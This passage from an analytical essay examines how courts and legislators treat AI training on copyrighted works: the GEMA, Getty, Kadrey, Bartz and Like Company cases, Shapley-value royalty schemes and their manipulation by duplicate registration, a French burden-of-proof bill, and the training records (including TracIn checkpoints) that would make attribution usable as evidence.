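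The London court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, finding that the model didn't store Getty's pictures. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK. Differences in the facts could explain why the German and English results differ, because GEMA could point to specific works coming out of a model. The courts also seem to disagree about the law, since the German judges didn't think it mattered that the works weren't stored in any recognisable form.

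US courts haven't yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper expect them to take a functional approach and treat the model as a copy only if the work is easy to extract. On that approach, Llama 3.1 70B would contain *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, but the prediction doesn't obviously favour either side, since developers would be at risk if their models had memorised much of a book. In *Kadrey*, the judge noted that nobody had got Llama to produce more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books, which fits the finding that little of *Sandman Slim*, one of those books, can be extracted.

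In *Bartz*, Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and the authors' complaint was not about outputs. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. Authors could check whether a book qualified by looking it up on a list drawn from the downloaded files. The largest of these payouts therefore used a file list for the purpose that people hope attribution will serve.

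In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher without such a list claims that Google trained Gemini on its news articles and that the chatbot repeated them to users. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) finds nothing to support the assumption that Google used the articles for training, and advises the Court not to answer the questions on that point. It adds that developers may generally train on protected works under the text and data mining exception. That view is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's narrower reading. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court held that the exception covers copying to compile a training set but not the training itself.

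The publisher's better argument concerns articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering a question. Szpunar presumes this happened. According to the summary of his opinion in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), it matters whether the chatbot got around a barrier such as a paywall, and whether its answer repeats the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. A log of retrieved pages and a comparison of the answer with the article would settle most of that. The opinion doesn't bind the Court.

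### Paying authors according to influence

Developers who can't tell whose work produced an output might still share revenue with the owners of their training data, based on an estimate of what each owner contributed. In 2024 Jiachen Wang and colleagues proposed dividing it by Shapley values, which average what an owner's data adds over every order in which the owners could join. Suppose a model would earn 6 million a year if trained only on publisher A's books, 4 million if trained only on publisher B's, and 8 million if trained on both. A adds 6 million if it joins first and 4 million if it joins second, so it gets 5 million. B adds 4 million if first and 2 million if second, so it gets 3 million.

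In 2025 the Swedish music rights society STIM introduced a licence that requires AI music companies to use attribution software, so that STIM can pay royalties to the songwriters whose music influenced an output. An advantage over a lawsuit is that nobody has to prove copying, because the parties agree in advance to accept the software's estimates.

Those estimates would still have to be accurate enough to base payments on. For a few large catalogues, a developer could test the estimates by training small models with and without each catalogue. If millions of individual authors were to be paid, most shares would be smaller than the error in the estimate. Two authors with similar books might get very different payments because of the random order in which the developer trained the model on their books.

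Data owners could also game the formula. If B registers a copy of its catalogue under a second company's name, the same calculation gives B and the second company 1.67 million each. B's total rises from 3 million to 3.33 million and A's falls to 4.67 million, although the model is no better. Removing duplicates would deal with exact copies, but probably not with a thousand lightly reworded versions of the same book.

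Influence may not be the right basis for payment. Copyright normally lets authors refuse a use or set a price for it, even if the user gets little out of the work. A flat payment for each book, as in the *Bartz* settlement, is cruder than payment by influence but requires only a list of the books. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in *Like Company* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of AI licences without settling whether creators consent or how they share the revenue. Better attribution could help divide the revenue, but it would not resolve the question of consent.

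### Presuming that the developer used the work

Some legislators would prefer to shift the burden of proof to AI companies. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would presume that an AI company had used a protected work if some evidence made this plausible. The company would then have to prove that it hadn't. This is attractive because the company chose the training data and the author has no access to them. The presumption might have helped the publisher Like Company, although it would still have needed some initial evidence.

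A lot depends on what counts as that evidence. A long, distinctive passage from the book in the model's output would be a good reason to ask the developer for an explanation. A positive membership test would not be enough, because a test that wrongly flags 1% of texts would flag 1,000 of every 100,000 books the developer never used, and each could lead to an unfounded claim. The developer's appearance on a list of companies that scraped a certain website would fall between the two.

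The main objection is that it's difficult to prove a book wasn't in the training text. A developer with a complete, searchable copy of that text can come close, but might find quotations from the book in reviews and have to argue about whether those count. A small company that builds on someone else's model never had the text. It could reasonably be allowed to point to its supplier, since otherwise it would owe money for choices it didn't make and can't investigate.

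A presumption would at least give developers a reason to keep records. Without it, a developer that has deleted its training data is in a better position than one that kept the data. The presumption also wouldn't decide the whole case, because a developer that had used the book could still rely on fair use in the United States or the text and data mining exception in the EU.

### Records that would make attribution usable as evidence

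A court's expert could answer most of the author's questions if developers kept the following, and let the expert search them without publishing them:

| Record | What the expert could find out |
|---|---|
| The training text, including duplicates that the developer removed | Whether the book was there, in whole or in part, and how often |
| The source and date of each file, and any opt-out or access restriction at the time | Whether the developer had lawful access and respected the author's choice |
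| The order of the training data, and copies of the model saved along the way | Which texts changed the model, and at what stage |
| The exact model version, settings and prompt behind a disputed output | Whether someone else can reproduce the output |
| Logs of pages that a chatbot retrieved | Whether an article reached the answer through the web and not through training |

Developers sometimes propose to keep only a digital fingerprint of each file, which saves space and protects secrets. But changing a single comma in the file completely changes an ordinary fingerprint, so an expert couldn't use it to find an edition with different formatting or a chapter copied onto a blog.

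The saved copies of the model are particularly important for attribution. A method called TracIn uses them to compare the gradients of a training text and an output at many points during training, then adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues note that this also lets TracIn give different scores to duplicate texts, whose effects depend on when the model was trained on them. A developer that keeps only the finished model can't supply the earlier copies TracIn needs, even under a court order.

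Even with good records, an expert should have to show how often the method is wrong. To test this, the developer could supply 200 works in similar genres, half of them from the training set, without saying which half. For a claim about contribution, the expert could train smaller models with every copy of the book removed and check whether the attribution scores had predicted the change. This would be affordable, but the expert would have to warn that smaller models can memorise less. Cooper and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised much less than the 70-billion-parameter version, so a small substitute could wrongly suggest that a book had left no trace. The expert would still need to run the extraction test on the full model.
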